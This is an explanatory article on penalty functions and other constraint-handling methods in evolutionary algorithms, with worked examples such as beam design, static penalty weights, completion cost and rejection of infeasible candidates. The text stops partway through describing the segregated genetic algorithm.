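# Penalty functions and constraint handling in evolutionary algorithms

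## Why do evolutionary algorithms need a rule for constraints?

An evolutionary algorithm is an optimisation method that works on a population of proposed solutions. It scores them, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies and mixtures of those, and repeats this many times. Engineers and planners use it for problems that are hard to solve with more direct mathematics, from structural design to timetabling. Almost all of these problems have constraints. For example, a beam must carry its load, and a teacher cannot be in two rooms at once. The techniques that make an evolutionary algorithm satisfy constraints are called constraint handling. The oldest and most common is the penalty function, which worsens the score of any proposed solution that breaks a constraint.

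Evolutionary algorithms have no built-in way to handle constraints because of how the evolutionary cycle works. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, remarks that users tend to overlook that these algorithms are procedures for unconstrained optimisation.

### The evolutionary cycle

Evolutionary algorithms differ a good deal in detail, but Michalewicz, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, a survey from the mid-1990s, gives a skeleton that fits nearly all of them:

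1. Create a population of candidates, usually at random. A candidate is one proposed solution, stored as a string of bits, a list of numbers or some other data structure.
2. Evaluate every candidate, which gives each one a fitness.
3. Select candidates for the next generation, with a bias towards the fitter ones.
4. Alter some of the selected candidates to produce new ones.
5. Evaluate the new population and go back to step 3, until time runs out or progress stops.

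In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random, usually two, keeps the best, and repeats the draw until the new population is full. In ranking selection, it sorts the whole population and assigns a fixed probability to each rank, so the best candidate might always have a 0.15 chance of being selected and the runner-up 0.14, whatever the gap between their scores. Proportional selection, an older method, makes each candidate's chance proportional to its fitness. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes the odds, a weakness that the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* list among the reasons for using ranks instead. Under tournament or ranking selection, a rule for handling constraints affects the search only by changing the order of the candidates.

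The two main variation operators are crossover and mutation. Crossover combines parts of two parents. For example, cutting 00000 and 11111 after the second position and swapping the tails gives 00111 and 11000. Mutation makes a small random change to a single candidate, such as flipping one bit. Michalewicz reports that genetic algorithms of that period usually used populations of 50 to 100, with crossover probabilities between 0.65 and 1.00 and mutation probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01.

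Those settings belong to the genetic algorithm, which originally worked on bit strings and relied mostly on crossover. Evolution strategies began with numerical problems and rely more on mutation. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace them to Germany in the 1960s. Each candidate consists of two vectors, a proposed solution x and a set of step sizes σ. Mutation first multiplies each step size by a random factor, then adds normally distributed noise to x, using the new step sizes as standard deviations. Selection acts on the step sizes along with the solutions they helped produce, so the algorithm adjusts its own mutation as it runs. Eiben and Smith (2011), in *Evolution Strategies*, add that parents are chosen uniformly at random, so only the choice of survivors favours better solutions. The algorithm keeps either the best of the offspring alone (the "comma" scheme) or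 the best of parents and offspring together (the "plus" scheme). A rule for constraints therefore affects the choice of parents in a typical genetic algorithm, but the choice of survivors in an evolution strategy.

In evolutionary algorithms, the evaluation step is, as Michalewicz puts it, the only link between the problem and the algorithm. Crossover and mutation change symbols without regard to what the symbols stand for. Suppose an engineer wants the lightest beam that will hold a given load, but supplies weight as the only score. Because the score does not include the load requirement, selection favours thinner beams in every generation, and the population ends up as thin as the limits on the variables permit, with no beam that holds the load.

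For a long time, researchers doing numerical work could ignore constraint handling. Michalewicz observes that most studies used functions, such as the five De Jong proposed in 1975, whose only constraints were an upper and lower bound on each variable. People working on knapsack, scheduling and timetabling problems had to deal with constraints much earlier, and they invented remedies case by case.

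### The constrained problem

The standard statement of the problem is:

minimise f(x)
subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m
and h_j(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, p

Here x is the vector of decision variables and f is the objective. Each g_i is an inequality constraint, satisfied when g_i(x) is zero or less. For example, if the stress in the beam may not exceed 200 megapascals, g(x) is the stress minus 200. Each h_j is an equality constraint, such as the requirement that the fractions of a mixture add up to one.

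A candidate is feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible otherwise. The feasible candidates form the feasible region. Michalewicz does not assume that this region is convex or connected, and illustrates it with a region in four separate pieces. Its boundary may also be unknown. Coello Coello points out that in many applications the constraints have no algebraic form and come out of a simulation, so the only way to find out whether a candidate is feasible is to run the simulation.

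An inequality constraint is active at x when g_i(x) = 0, meaning that the candidate meets it with no slack. Equality constraints are active at every feasible point. This matters because, as Coello Coello notes, many problems given to evolutionary algorithms have their best solution on the boundary of the feasible region. For example, the lightest safe beam is only just strong enough, since any extra strength would add weight. A search for it has to generate candidates close to that boundary, and many of them will be infeasible.

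### Measuring how far a candidate is from feasible

Most methods need a number v(x) that is zero for feasible candidates and positive for all others. Coello Coello distinguishes three things it could measure: the bare fact of infeasibility, the amount by which a candidate breaks the constraints, or the effort needed to repair it. The amount is the usual choice, and the general form is

v(x) = Σ_i max(0, g_i(x))^a + Σ_j |h_j(x)|^b

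where the exponents a and b are normally 1 or 2. The maximum ensures that a satisfied inequality adds nothing, so slack in one constraint cannot pay for a breach of another.

The violation measure v is linear with an exponent of 1 and squared with an exponent of 2. The effect is easiest to see for a beam with a single variable, its thickness t, in units where t = 1 is the thinnest beam that holds and the weight is also t. The constraint is 1 − t ≤ 0, and the penalised score is F(t) = t + R v(t), where R is the penalty weight. With linear violation, any R above 1 puts the minimum of F exactly at t = 1. With squared violation, the minimum is at t = 1 − 1/(2R), which is 0.9 for R = 5 and 0.99 for R = 50. The beam always comes out slightly too thin because, very close to the boundary, the squared penalty is smaller than the weight saved. However, the squared penalty is smooth at the boundary,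 which helps methods that follow gradients but is of little use to an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't need them.

Adding constraint violations together is a problem when they are measured in different units. Suppose the beam has a stress limit of 200,000,000 pascals and a deflection limit of 0.005 metres. One candidate exceeds the stress limit by 1 per cent, and another bends twice as far as allowed. In raw units their violations are 2,000,000 and 0.005, so the second candidate looks almost feasible, and squaring the violations makes the imbalance far worse. Dividing each violation by its limit gives 0.01 and 1 instead. *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) accordingly defines the sum of violations over normalised constraints. Normalising still involves a judgement about priorities, because it treats exceeding the stress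 limit by 1 per cent as equal to exceeding the deflection limit by 1 per cent, and an engineer may disagree. When a limit is zero, the user has to choose another scale.

Equalities need a further adjustment. If two variables between 0 and 1 must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1, the feasible region is a line across a square. A line has no area, so a random real-valued mutation has essentially no chance of landing on it. The normal remedy, in both surveys, is to replace h(x) = 0 with

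|h(x)| − ε ≤ 0

where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.01 the line becomes a band that covers about 2 per cent of the square, and with ε = 0.0001 about 0.02 per cent. A wider band is easier to find, but it also admits candidates that do not quite satisfy the original equation, and a search can profit from that slack.

Even a well-scaled v(x) may be a poor guide to how promising a candidate is. Michalewicz describes a knapsack with a capacity of 99 and two infeasible candidates of equal profit, one weighing 100 and the other 105. The lighter one is clearly better by amount of violation, since it exceeds the capacity by 1 rather than 6. But the heavier one may contain an item of weight 6 that adds almost nothing to the profit and can be removed to give an excellent feasible solution, whereas the lighter one may hold only large and valuable items. This is the argument for measuring the effort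 of repair instead, though doing so requires working out the repair first.

### Penalties from outside and from inside

Classical optimisation has two kinds of penalty, exterior and interior. The penalties described so far are exterior, meaning they are zero throughout the feasible region and positive outside it. An interior penalty, or barrier, is small deep inside the feasible region and rises to infinity at the boundary, so a search that starts inside stays inside. Fiacco (1967), in *Mathematical Programming by Generalized Sequential Unconstrained Methods*, set out the defining properties of both. As the parameter of an interior penalty shrinks to zero, the penalty approaches zero at every point strictly inside the region, and the search can move closer to the boundary. As the parameter of an exterior penalty grows, the penalty goes to infinity at every infeasible point and to zero at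 every feasible one.

For the one-variable beam, a barrier score could be t + r/(t − 1), for t above 1. Its minimum is at t = 1 + √r, which is 1.1 for r = 0.01 and 1.01 for r = 0.0001. As r shrinks, the barrier approaches the right thickness from above, through beams that are slightly too heavy, whereas the squared exterior penalty approaches it from below, through beams that fail. An engineer who might have to stop early would presumably prefer the barrier.

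Evolutionary work nevertheless settled on exterior penalties. The main reason, according to Coello Coello, is that an interior method needs a feasible starting point, and in many of the intended applications finding even one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello add that the first generation may contain only infeasible candidates. A barrier also relies on the search taking small, controlled steps, whereas crossover and mutation can jump over it. The formula then gives misleading scores. With r = 0.01, a failed beam of thickness 0.9 scores 0.8, better than any beam that holds. A barrier would therefore leave the original problem unsolved, because candidates outside the region would still need a separate rule.

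### From clamped membranes to genetic algorithms

The exterior idea is older than the computer programs that use it. In a 1941 address, printed in 1943 as *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, the mathematician Richard Courant considered a membrane clamped along its edge, so that its deflection there must be zero. He left the edge free and added to the energy the squared deflection summed along the edge, multiplied by a stiffness. As the stiffness grows without bound, the solution tends to that of the clamped membrane. He wrote that rigid constraints are "only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces". In the notation used here, this is a squared violation with R going to infinity.

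Coello Coello gives the usual history of penalty functions, in which Courant originated the idea and Carroll, and then Fiacco and McCormick, expanded it. This history doesn't distinguish between two kinds of penalty. Carroll (1961), in *The Created Response Surface Technique for Optimizing Nonlinear, Restrained Systems*, presented an interior method, whose chief merit was that it never crossed a constraint boundary. Shanno (2012) traces the interior idea to an unpublished 1955 manuscript by Frisch. Fiacco and McCormick (1964), in *The Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Technique for Nonlinear Programing*, supplied the theory for convex problems, showing that a sequence of unconstrained minimisations produces feasible points with steadily falling objective values. The penalties in evolutionary algorithms are closer to Courant's than to Carroll's.

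Barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recounts that newer techniques almost entirely displaced them in the 1970s. Researchers began using exterior penalties in genetic algorithms in the 1980s. In 1989, Richardson and colleagues, quoted by Michalewicz, wrote that attempts to apply genetic algorithms to constrained problems had followed only two approaches, changing the operators or penalising the strings that broke a constraint. Penalties became the most popular approach, which Deb (2000), in *An efficient constraint handling method for genetic algorithms*, attributes to their simplicity. Adding a penalty changes only one line of the program, the evaluation, and the hard part is choosing R.

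### Five ways to respond

By the mid-1990s Michalewicz was describing a much wider range of methods. Later surveys group them differently: Coello Coello uses five groups, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello use four, and the borders between groups are partly a matter of taste. For a newcomer, it is more useful to ask what happens to a particular infeasible candidate. For example, beam A weighs 80 kilograms and exceeds its stress limit by 10 per cent, so its normalised linear violation is 0.1. Beam B weighs 100 kilograms and is feasible.

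- Penalise. Beam A's score becomes 80 + 0.1R, and B's stays at 100. Beam A wins if R is below 200 and loses if R is above it.
- Reject. The algorithm throws A away without asking how close it came. Michalewicz describes this as a popular option in evolution strategies.
- Compare differently. The algorithm leaves the objective as it is and changes the rule for ranking candidates, for instance by placing every feasible candidate ahead of every infeasible one. Beam B then wins, and no R enters into it.
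- Repair. A procedure thickens A until it holds. If that brings it to 90 kilograms, the repaired beam beats B. Decoders and special operators, which are designed to produce only feasible candidates in the first place, have the same aim.
- Treat violation as an objective. The algorithm minimises weight and violation side by side. Beam A is better on weight and B on violation, so neither beats the other outright and the population can keep both.

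## How large should a fixed penalty be?

A static penalty uses the same weight R in every generation. R sets how much the objective must improve to offset one more unit of violation.

### The weight as a price

A simple example is minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The unconstrained minimum is at x = 2, where the objective is 0, but the best feasible candidate is x = 1, where the objective is 1 and the constraint is active. Any candidate above 1 violates the constraint by v = x − 1.

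Under a linear penalty, such a candidate scores (x − 2)² + R(x − 1). The derivative is 2(x − 2) + R, so the minimum lies at x = 2 − R/2. It moves down from 2 as R grows, reaches 1 at R = 2, and stays there for every larger R. Under a squared penalty, the derivative is 2(x − 2) + 2R(x − 1), so the minimum lies at x = (2 + R)/(1 + R). This minimum stays slightly outside the feasible region however large R becomes, as with the one-variable beam in the previous section.

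| R | Optimum with linear penalty | Optimum with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

The threshold of 2 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which measures how fast the best attainable objective improves as the limit loosens. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best objective from 1 to 0.9801, a decrease of about 2 per unit. If the penalty per unit of violation is less than 2, some violation lowers the total score, so the best-scoring candidate is infeasible. A penalty above 2 per unit prevents this. The squared penalty grows at a rate of 2Rv, which varies with the size of the violation and is zero at the boundary.

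The multiplier needed depends on the constraint's units. Rewriting x ≤ 1 as 100x ≤ 100 makes every violation a hundred times larger and cuts the threshold from 2 to 0.02. A multiplier that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide to another problem, unless both scale their constraints the same way.

On problems with discrete choices, there may not be a multiplier that gives the best feasible candidate the best score. Suppose we are minimizing over three candidates. The first has an objective of 0 and breaks the constraint by 1. The second has an objective of 10 and meets the constraint with a slack of 1. The third has an objective of 6 and meets the constraint exactly, so it is the best feasible candidate. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard method in integer programming, adds λg(x) to the objective, which raises the score for violation and lowers it for slack. The scores are then λ, 10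 − λ and 6. The third candidate beats the first only if λ is above 6, and beats the second only if λ is below 4, so no value of λ gives it the best score.

*Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010), a thesis on nurse scheduling, reports a general result of this kind. Hadj-Alouane and Bean proved that, for a broad class of integer problems, no set of weights guarantees the optimal solution under a linear penalty in Lagrangian relaxation, but some set of weights always finds it under a quadratic penalty. In the three-candidate case, the quadratic penalty helps because it is never negative, so slack does not improve a candidate's score, and any weight above 6 ranks the third candidate first. The linear penalties used in evolutionary algorithms also ignore slack, so they avoid the same problem.

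### The minimum penalty rule

Let f* be the objective of the best feasible solution. An infeasible candidate x outranks that solution whenever f(x) + R v(x) is below f*. To prevent this, R has to exceed

(f* − f(x)) / v(x)

for every infeasible x. The largest of these ratios is the lowest safe weight. (Runarsson and Yao apply the same reasoning to pairs of candidates, and call the resulting ratio a critical penalty coefficient.) For the linear penalty in the example above, the ratio is 2 − v. It approaches 2 close to the boundary, which is the multiplier again. For the squared penalty it is 2/v − 1, which grows without limit as v shrinks, so no finite weight is safe.

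If a computer stores x with limited precision, a finite R is enough even for the squared penalty. With ten bits for the range from 0 to 3, the smallest possible violation is 3/1023, and any R above 681 is enough. This is about 340 times the weight a linear penalty needs.

The minimum penalty rule is to set the penalty weight just above the lowest safe value. It is usually credited to Davis, Le Riche and Haftka, and Smith and Tate. In *Optimization of Composite Structures by Genetic Algorithms*, Le Riche (1994) describes it as keeping the penalty just above the limit below which infeasible designs become optimal. He cites his own earlier work and a 1989 paper by Richardson and colleagues.

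Raising R further does not change the optimum in the linear example, where R = 2,000 gives exactly the same result as R = 2. The reason to keep R small is its effect on how the search reaches that optimum. Beam A from the previous section weighs 80 kilograms and has a violation of 0.1. If its repaired weight of 90 kilograms is the best any safe beam can reach, the ratio for beam A is (90 − 80)/0.1 = 100. At R = 110, it scores 91 and beats the feasible 100-kilogram beam B, so it stays in the population, one mutation away from the best design. At R = 1,000, it scores 180 and is eliminated.

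Le Riche similarly argues that heavy penalties confine the search to feasible regions and close off short cuts through infeasible ones, which encourages the population to settle on a local optimum. Coello Coello describes two such cases. When the optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible region, a high penalty quickly drives the population into the interior, and it cannot get back to the boundary. When the feasible region consists of separate pieces, the population moves into one piece and cannot cross to another unless the two are very close. If the penalty is too low, the search spends much of its time among infeasible candidates because their penalties are negligible next to the objective.

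The rule is hard to apply because the ratio contains f*, which the user is trying to find, and is often largest near a boundary whose location is unknown. When the constraints are simulated, the user can only sample the ratio, one simulator run at a time. Li and Zhang (2015) proposed formulas for a minimum penalty coefficient. They set the weight slightly above it, combined this penalty with differential evolution (an evolutionary algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones), and tested the result on 22 benchmark functions and five engineering problems. For some problems, the user can work out suitable weights in advance from the problem's structure. According to *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems*, Johnson and colleagues proved that one constant set of weights guarantees a feasible solution to every instance of a graph colouring problem,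 at least for their penalty function. Le Riche saw no general solution in either genetic algorithms or classical numerical methods, and thought tuning the penalty for each problem could be worthwhile.

Le Riche's own experiments suggest that the shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. He used a genetic algorithm to look for the thinnest composite laminate, a plate made of layers of fibre each laid at one of a few permitted angles, that would withstand a given load. The most efficient penalty combined a fixed term for any infeasible design with a term proportional to the violation.

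A plausible reason is that thickness changes in whole layers. Suppose one design saves 2 layers and falls 1 per cent short of the required strength, while another saves 8 layers and falls 20 per cent short. A proportional penalty needs a weight above 200 to outweigh the first design's saving, but that weight penalizes the second design by more than 40 layers for a saving of 8. If a fixed penalty of 2 layers is added, the weight can drop to just over 30, and the second design's penalty only slightly exceeds its saving. The combined penalty is therefore close to the minimum needed for both designs, which a single proportional weight cannot achieve.

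### Completion cost

The best-known advice on designing penalties comes from Richardson, Palmer and colleagues (1989), in *Some Guidelines for Genetic Algorithms with Penalty Functions*. It is based on completion cost, the cost of turning an infeasible solution into a feasible one. The term makes most sense when an infeasible solution is literally incomplete. Suppose a town wants the cheapest set of fire stations that puts every district within reach of one. A plan that leaves two districts uncovered is infeasible, and its completion cost is the price of the extra stations it needs.

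Coello Coello summarises the advice in four guidelines:

1. Penalties that depend on the distance from feasibility perform better than penalties that depend only on the number of violated constraints.
2. If a problem has few constraints and few feasible solutions, a penalty based only on the number of violations is unlikely to produce any solution.
3. Two quantities are enough to construct a good penalty: the maximum completion cost and the expected completion cost.
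4. The penalty should be close to the expected completion cost and should not often fall below it. More accurate penalties give better solutions, and a search whose penalty is often too low may find none.

A problem with a single constraint shows the reason for the second guideline most clearly. Every infeasible candidate receives the same penalty, so the objective alone determines how they rank. In most problems the objective improves away from the feasible region, so selection moves the population in that direction until a feasible candidate turns up by chance.

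Counting violated constraints can produce a poor penalty even when there are many constraints, as the fire station example shows. If the two uncovered districts are neighbours, one station costing 3 might serve both. If they are far apart, the town might need two stations costing 7 in total. At 2.5 per uncovered district, the penalty is 5 in both cases. In the first case, this is more than the completion cost of 3, so completing the plan improves its score. In the second, it is less than the completion cost of 7, so the plan scores better unfinished and selection favours leaving the districts uncovered.

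The fourth guideline and the minimum penalty rule are closely related. A penalty equal to the completion cost gives an infeasible candidate the same score as some feasible solution. No feasible solution is better than f*, so no infeasible candidate can outrank the optimum. In the (x − 2)² example, moving a candidate back to x = 1 raises the objective by 2v − v², and a linear penalty with R = 2 adds 2v, which is always v² more.

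*Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* points out that the completion cost is difficult to calculate in practice, that one infeasible solution often has many completions at different costs, and that even a good estimate may be wrong for part of the run, because different stages of the search need different amounts of pressure. Coello Coello adds that it is unclear how to combine the maximum and the expected cost into one penalty. Most users therefore substitute the sum of constraint violations. This makes the weight R necessary again, because the sum is in units of the constraints, whereas completion cost is in units of the objective and needs no weight.

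Incomplete solutions can also be worth keeping regardless of how much each would cost to complete, because, as the thesis notes, two infeasible but otherwise very good solutions may combine into a feasible one. Suppose one plan covers the eastern half of the town very cheaply and neglects the west, and another does the reverse. Crossover in the middle can produce a cheap plan that covers everything, but not if a high penalty has already removed both parents. The thesis also warns that if the penalty is too low, particularly when constraints are tight, a slightly infeasible solution with an excellent objective can dominate the population. The run may then end without a single feasible candidate, which would make it worthless for a problem like a nurse rota.

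### Levels, counts and no weight at all

Several static schemes from the 1990s tried to improve on a single weight. Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, describes one by Homaifar, Lai and Qi (1994). The user divides the possible violations of each constraint into l levels and gives each level its own weight, with larger weights for worse violations. The score is

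F(x) = f(x) + Σ_j R_ij max(0, g_j(x))²

where R_ij is the weight for constraint j at level i, the level into which the candidate's violation falls.

For m constraints the scheme needs m(2l + 1) parameters, because each constraint requires the number of levels (l), l boundaries between them and l weights. Five constraints with four levels need 45 parameters, and even with only two levels, Coello Coello's example of six constraints needs 30. The user also has to know roughly how large the violations will be before setting the boundaries.

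Michalewicz reported from experiments in 1995 that solution quality depended heavily on the penalty weights. With moderate weights the algorithm could converge to an infeasible solution, and with very large ones the method in effect rejected every infeasible candidate. He thought a good set of weights probably existed for any given problem but might be quite hard to find. He suggested that another algorithm should choose the weights based on features of the problem, such as the number and type of constraints and the share of the search space that is feasible.

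Levels also do little to fix the squared penalty's weakness near the boundary. In the (x − 2)² example, suppose the weight is 9 for violations below 0.2 and far larger above that. The optimum is still at 1.1, because only the lowest weight applies there. The higher levels can eliminate badly infeasible candidates. *A Compact Self-organizing Cellular Automata-based Genetic Algorithm* (2007) uses three levels in this way for structures with displacement limits. The third level's weight is so large that it effectively rules out any design that reaches it.

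Kuri Morales went in the other direction and ignored the size of violations altogether. A feasible candidate scores f(x). An infeasible one scores

K − s K/m

where s is the number of constraints it satisfies, m is the total number, and K is a very large constant, 10⁹ in the reported experiments. With four constraints, a candidate that satisfies three of them scores 250 million and one that satisfies none scores a billion. The algorithm never computes the objective of an infeasible candidate, so there is no trade-off to set. As long as K/m is larger than the objective of any feasible candidate, the exact value of K makes no difference under tournament selection.

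This contradicts the first guideline of Richardson and colleagues, yet Coello Coello reports that the method solved several difficult nonlinear problems. This was apparently because Kuri Morales used a self-adaptive genetic algorithm that could cope with the penalty. The algorithm could not cope on one function, where the first generation contained no feasible candidate and all the scores were equal or nearly equal. A separate run of the algorithm had to supply a better starting population. Coello Coello considers this a serious limitation for highly constrained problems, and it is what one would expect from the second guideline.

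Hoffmeister and Sprave used a penalty with no explicit weight, the square root of the summed squared violations. Leaving out the weight amounts to setting R = 1. With a single constraint the penalty is linear, and in the (x − 2)² example it puts the optimum at 1.5, well outside the feasible region. Coello Coello objects that the method assumes infeasible points will always score worse than feasible ones, which isn't always true. It did succeed on some real engineering problems, presumably ones where the objective and the violations happened to be on suitable scales.

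### A welded beam under different weights

In the late 1990s, Deb measured how the choice of penalty weight affects a genetic algorithm. The task was to minimize the cost of a welded beam by varying four dimensions of the weld and the beam. Five constraints covered shear stress, bending stress, buckling load, deflection and the requirement that the weld be no thicker than the beam. The best design in the literature had a cost of 2.38116.

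The algorithm stored each variable in 10 bits and used tournament selection and single-point crossover. Deb normalised the constraints, applied a single weight R to the squared violations, and ran the algorithm 50 times for each value of R, with a population of 80 and 500 generations. Each run therefore evaluated 40,080 candidates.

With R = 1, 13 of the 50 runs never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10 per cent of the best known cost. These runs failed because the penalty was too small to outweigh almost any saving in material. A beam that exceeds its stress limit by 10 per cent has a squared violation of 0.01, so at R = 1 the penalty is only 0.01, less than half a per cent of the cost of a good beam.

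With larger weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but in most runs the best design cost over 3.57, more than 50 per cent above the best known cost. Deb attributes this to premature convergence. Under a large R, the first feasible candidate beats every infeasible one it meets. In Deb's version of tournament selection, the best candidate always gets exactly two copies, so a lone feasible design could fill a population of 80 in about seven generations if crossover did not break up the copies. For the remaining generations, the algorithm searches around whichever feasible design it found first. Deb also says that where several constraints interact, large weights can distort the score enough to create local optima that the original problem does not have. He expects this to affect genetic algorithms less than classical methods, because genetic operators are partly random.

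The penalty is probably only part of the reason for the failure at large weights. Binary coding also did badly on two other test problems in the same paper when Deb used no penalty weight, and he attributes this mainly to its inability to keep the feasible candidates diverse. An algorithm better at maintaining diversity might have worked with a large R. The experiment also doesn't rule out a good fixed weight for this beam. An earlier study using a binary genetic algorithm with a population of 100 reached a cost of 2.43, about 2 per cent above the best known, although its results also depended largely on the weights.

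Deb concluded that penalty functions usually require many runs or adjusting the weight by hand. But he also reports that Michalewicz and Schoenauer recommended the static penalty after comparing constraint-handling methods on a set of test problems, because each of the more sophisticated methods worked well on some problems and poorly on others.

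## Should candidates that break constraints be discarded?

As the penalty weight R grows, a penalty comes closer to rejecting every infeasible candidate. The death penalty rejects them all, whether they break a constraint by 1 per cent or by 100, so the user doesn't have to choose a weight or measure the violation.

### Rejection in practice

Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe two ways to discard infeasible candidates. The algorithm either removes them or gives them all the worst possible fitness. According to Coello Coello, an algorithm that removes them normally keeps generating new candidates until one is feasible. If a share p of new candidates is feasible, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or 2 when half are feasible and 1,000 when 0.1 per cent are. If infeasible candidates are given the worst fitness instead, they take up places in the population. In the lecture notes *Constraint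 Satisfaction Methods*, Tauritz (2024) mentions a slight benefit: if selection is partly random, an infeasible candidate occasionally becomes a parent and adds some variety.

Discarding candidates that break constraints can save time because the algorithm doesn't have to compute their objective values. The saving is large when the constraints are quick to check and the objective is slow to compute, but there is none when both come from the same simulation.

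Evolution strategies commonly reject candidates that break constraints, which keeps every parent feasible. Michalewicz, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Constrained Engineering Problems* that rejection can't be used with equality constraints, because the feasible share of the search space is then zero.

Rejection can also distort the step sizes that an evolution strategy adapts. If a parent lies at distance d from a flat boundary, a step size of d/3 makes 99.9 per cent of its offspring feasible, but a step size of 3d makes only 63 per cent feasible. The surviving offspring therefore tend to have smaller step sizes, and the search may slow down before it reaches the optimum. Feasible offspring are even rarer at corners. Where six flat constraints meet at right angles, a small random mutation from the corner satisfies all of them only 1 time in 64.

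The method fails when the first generation contains no feasible candidate. Every candidate then has the same fitness, so selection cannot favor any of them. If infeasible candidates are removed instead, the algorithm cannot fill its first population.

*Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints*, a mid-1990s paper by Michalewicz, tested six methods on five problems, with a population of 70, 5,000 generations and ten runs each. Michalewicz estimated the feasible share of each search space by drawing a million random points. The share was 0.51 per cent for one problem and at most 0.011 per cent for the other four. From a random start, rejecting infeasible candidates produced meaningful results only on the problem with the largest share.

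Michalewicz then tested rejection with a feasible initial population, and the results were still generally poor. On a 13-variable problem with an optimum of −15, one run ended at −13.616, further from the optimum than any other method. That problem has only linear constraints, so its feasible region is convex and has no gaps. On an eight-variable problem with an optimum of about 7,049, only one run got below 8,000. However, three of the penalty methods ended with infeasible solutions to the same problem, which rejection cannot do. On a ten-variable problem, rejection from a feasible start also beat a method that raised its penalty in stages. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since most of the other methods had to find the feasible region first.

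One remedy is to look for feasible candidates first and optimise afterwards. Michalewicz and colleagues used such a method, introduced by Schoenauer and Xanthakis, to find the lightest ten-bar truss when each bar could have one of 36 cross-sections. At first the algorithm selected only for staying within the stress limits, while a separate mechanism kept the population diverse. Once 80 per cent of the population was feasible, which took fewer than 50 generations, the algorithm switched to minimising weight and rejected every infeasible candidate. All ten runs found the best design, after 487 generations on average. A simple penalty also worked after a little tuning, so this problem may not have been very demanding. On Michalewicz's ten-variable problem, where only about 3 random points in a million were feasible, the two-phase method gave no meaningful results.

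### Crossing a gap

Starting from a feasible candidate does not help if the best solution lies in a different feasible region. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 12 and the goal is to minimize f(x) = −x, so larger numbers are better. The numbers 0 to 3 and 7 to 10 are feasible, which makes 10 the best feasible candidate. The violation v is the distance to the nearest feasible number. The search holds one candidate, changes it by 1 at a time, and rejects any move that makes the score worse.

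With rejection, a search that starts at 0 climbs to 3 and stops there, because 4 is infeasible. With a penalty, the outcome depends on R:

| x | v | Score at R = 0.5 | Score at R = 1 | Score at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | −3.5 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −5.5 | −5 | −4 |
| 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 11 | 1 | −10.5 | −10 | −9 |
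| 12 | 2 | −11 | −10 | −8 |

Moving from 3 to 4, or from 4 to 5, changes the score by R − 1, so the search can cross the gap only if R is at most 1. But 10 scores better than 11 and 12 only if R is above 1, so no fixed weight meets both conditions. At R = 0.5 the search crosses the gap and continues to 12, and at R = 2 it stays at 3. At R = 1 it can drift across, but 10, 11 and 12 all tie.

The minimum penalty rule recommends a weight just above 1. This search can't cross the barrier even at that weight, but a low weight does keep the barrier small. Moving from 3 to 5 worsens the score by 0.2 at R = 1.1 and by 18 at R = 10, so an algorithm that sometimes keeps slightly worse candidates is much more likely to cross at the lower weight.

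One could also set R = 0.5 and record the best feasible candidate found along the way, which would be 10. This works because a search that moves along a line in steps of 1 must pass through 10 to reach 12. With many variables, the search could leave the feasible region far from the best feasible point and never visit it.

Larger steps can carry the search across the infeasible region even under rejection, but it needs a step of 4 to jump from 3 to 7. Tauritz notes that, in general, the widest infeasible stretch sets a minimum for the mutation rate, and that the user typically doesn't know this minimum. With a penalty and any R up to 3, a step of 3 is enough, because the search can move from 3 to 6 without worsening its score and continue in smaller steps from there.

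If steps of 1 or 2 in either direction are all equally likely and the penalty weight is between 1 and 2, crossing depends on chance. The search can't leave 3, but it can skip over it by moving from 2 to 4 and then to 6. Starting from 0, it visits 2 with probability 3/4 and moves from there to 4 half of the time. From 4, it is equally likely to continue to 6 or fall back to 3. It therefore crosses in 3 runs out of 16, and every run that crosses ends at 10. With the same steps, no run crosses if the search rejects candidates that break constraints.

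A population helps because its members can start on both sides of the infeasible region. If it contains ten random feasible candidates, the chance that all of them lie between 0 and 3 is 1 in 1,024. A population can also keep an infeasible candidate alongside better ones. At R = 1.1, a candidate at 4 loses a tournament against one at 3 but wins against one at 2, so it may survive long enough to produce offspring further across the region. This can no longer happen once copies of 3 have filled the population.

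### Searching from both sides of the boundary

Infeasible candidates are also useful when the feasible region has no gaps but the optimum lies on its boundary. If one beam is 5 per cent too thin and another is 5 per cent too thick, a crossover that averages its parents would find the right thickness at once, but rejection would already have discarded the thin beam. Michalewicz gives the example of planning a robot's path around obstacles. He doubts that a long feasible detour should always rank above a nearly straight path that clips an obstacle, because the straighter path may need only a small correction.

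Le Riche and colleagues built this idea into the segregated genetic algorithm, which applies a heavy and a mild penalty at the same time. Michalewicz and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Create 2m random candidates and score each of them under both penalties.
2. Sort them into two ranked lists, one for each penalty.
3. Take the best candidate from the heavy-penalty list, then the best remaining one from the mild-penalty list, and continue alternating until m candidates have been chosen.
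4. Produce m offspring from these by selection, crossover and mutation, with parents from both groups free to mix.
5. Combine parents and offspring into a new set of 2m, and return to step 2.

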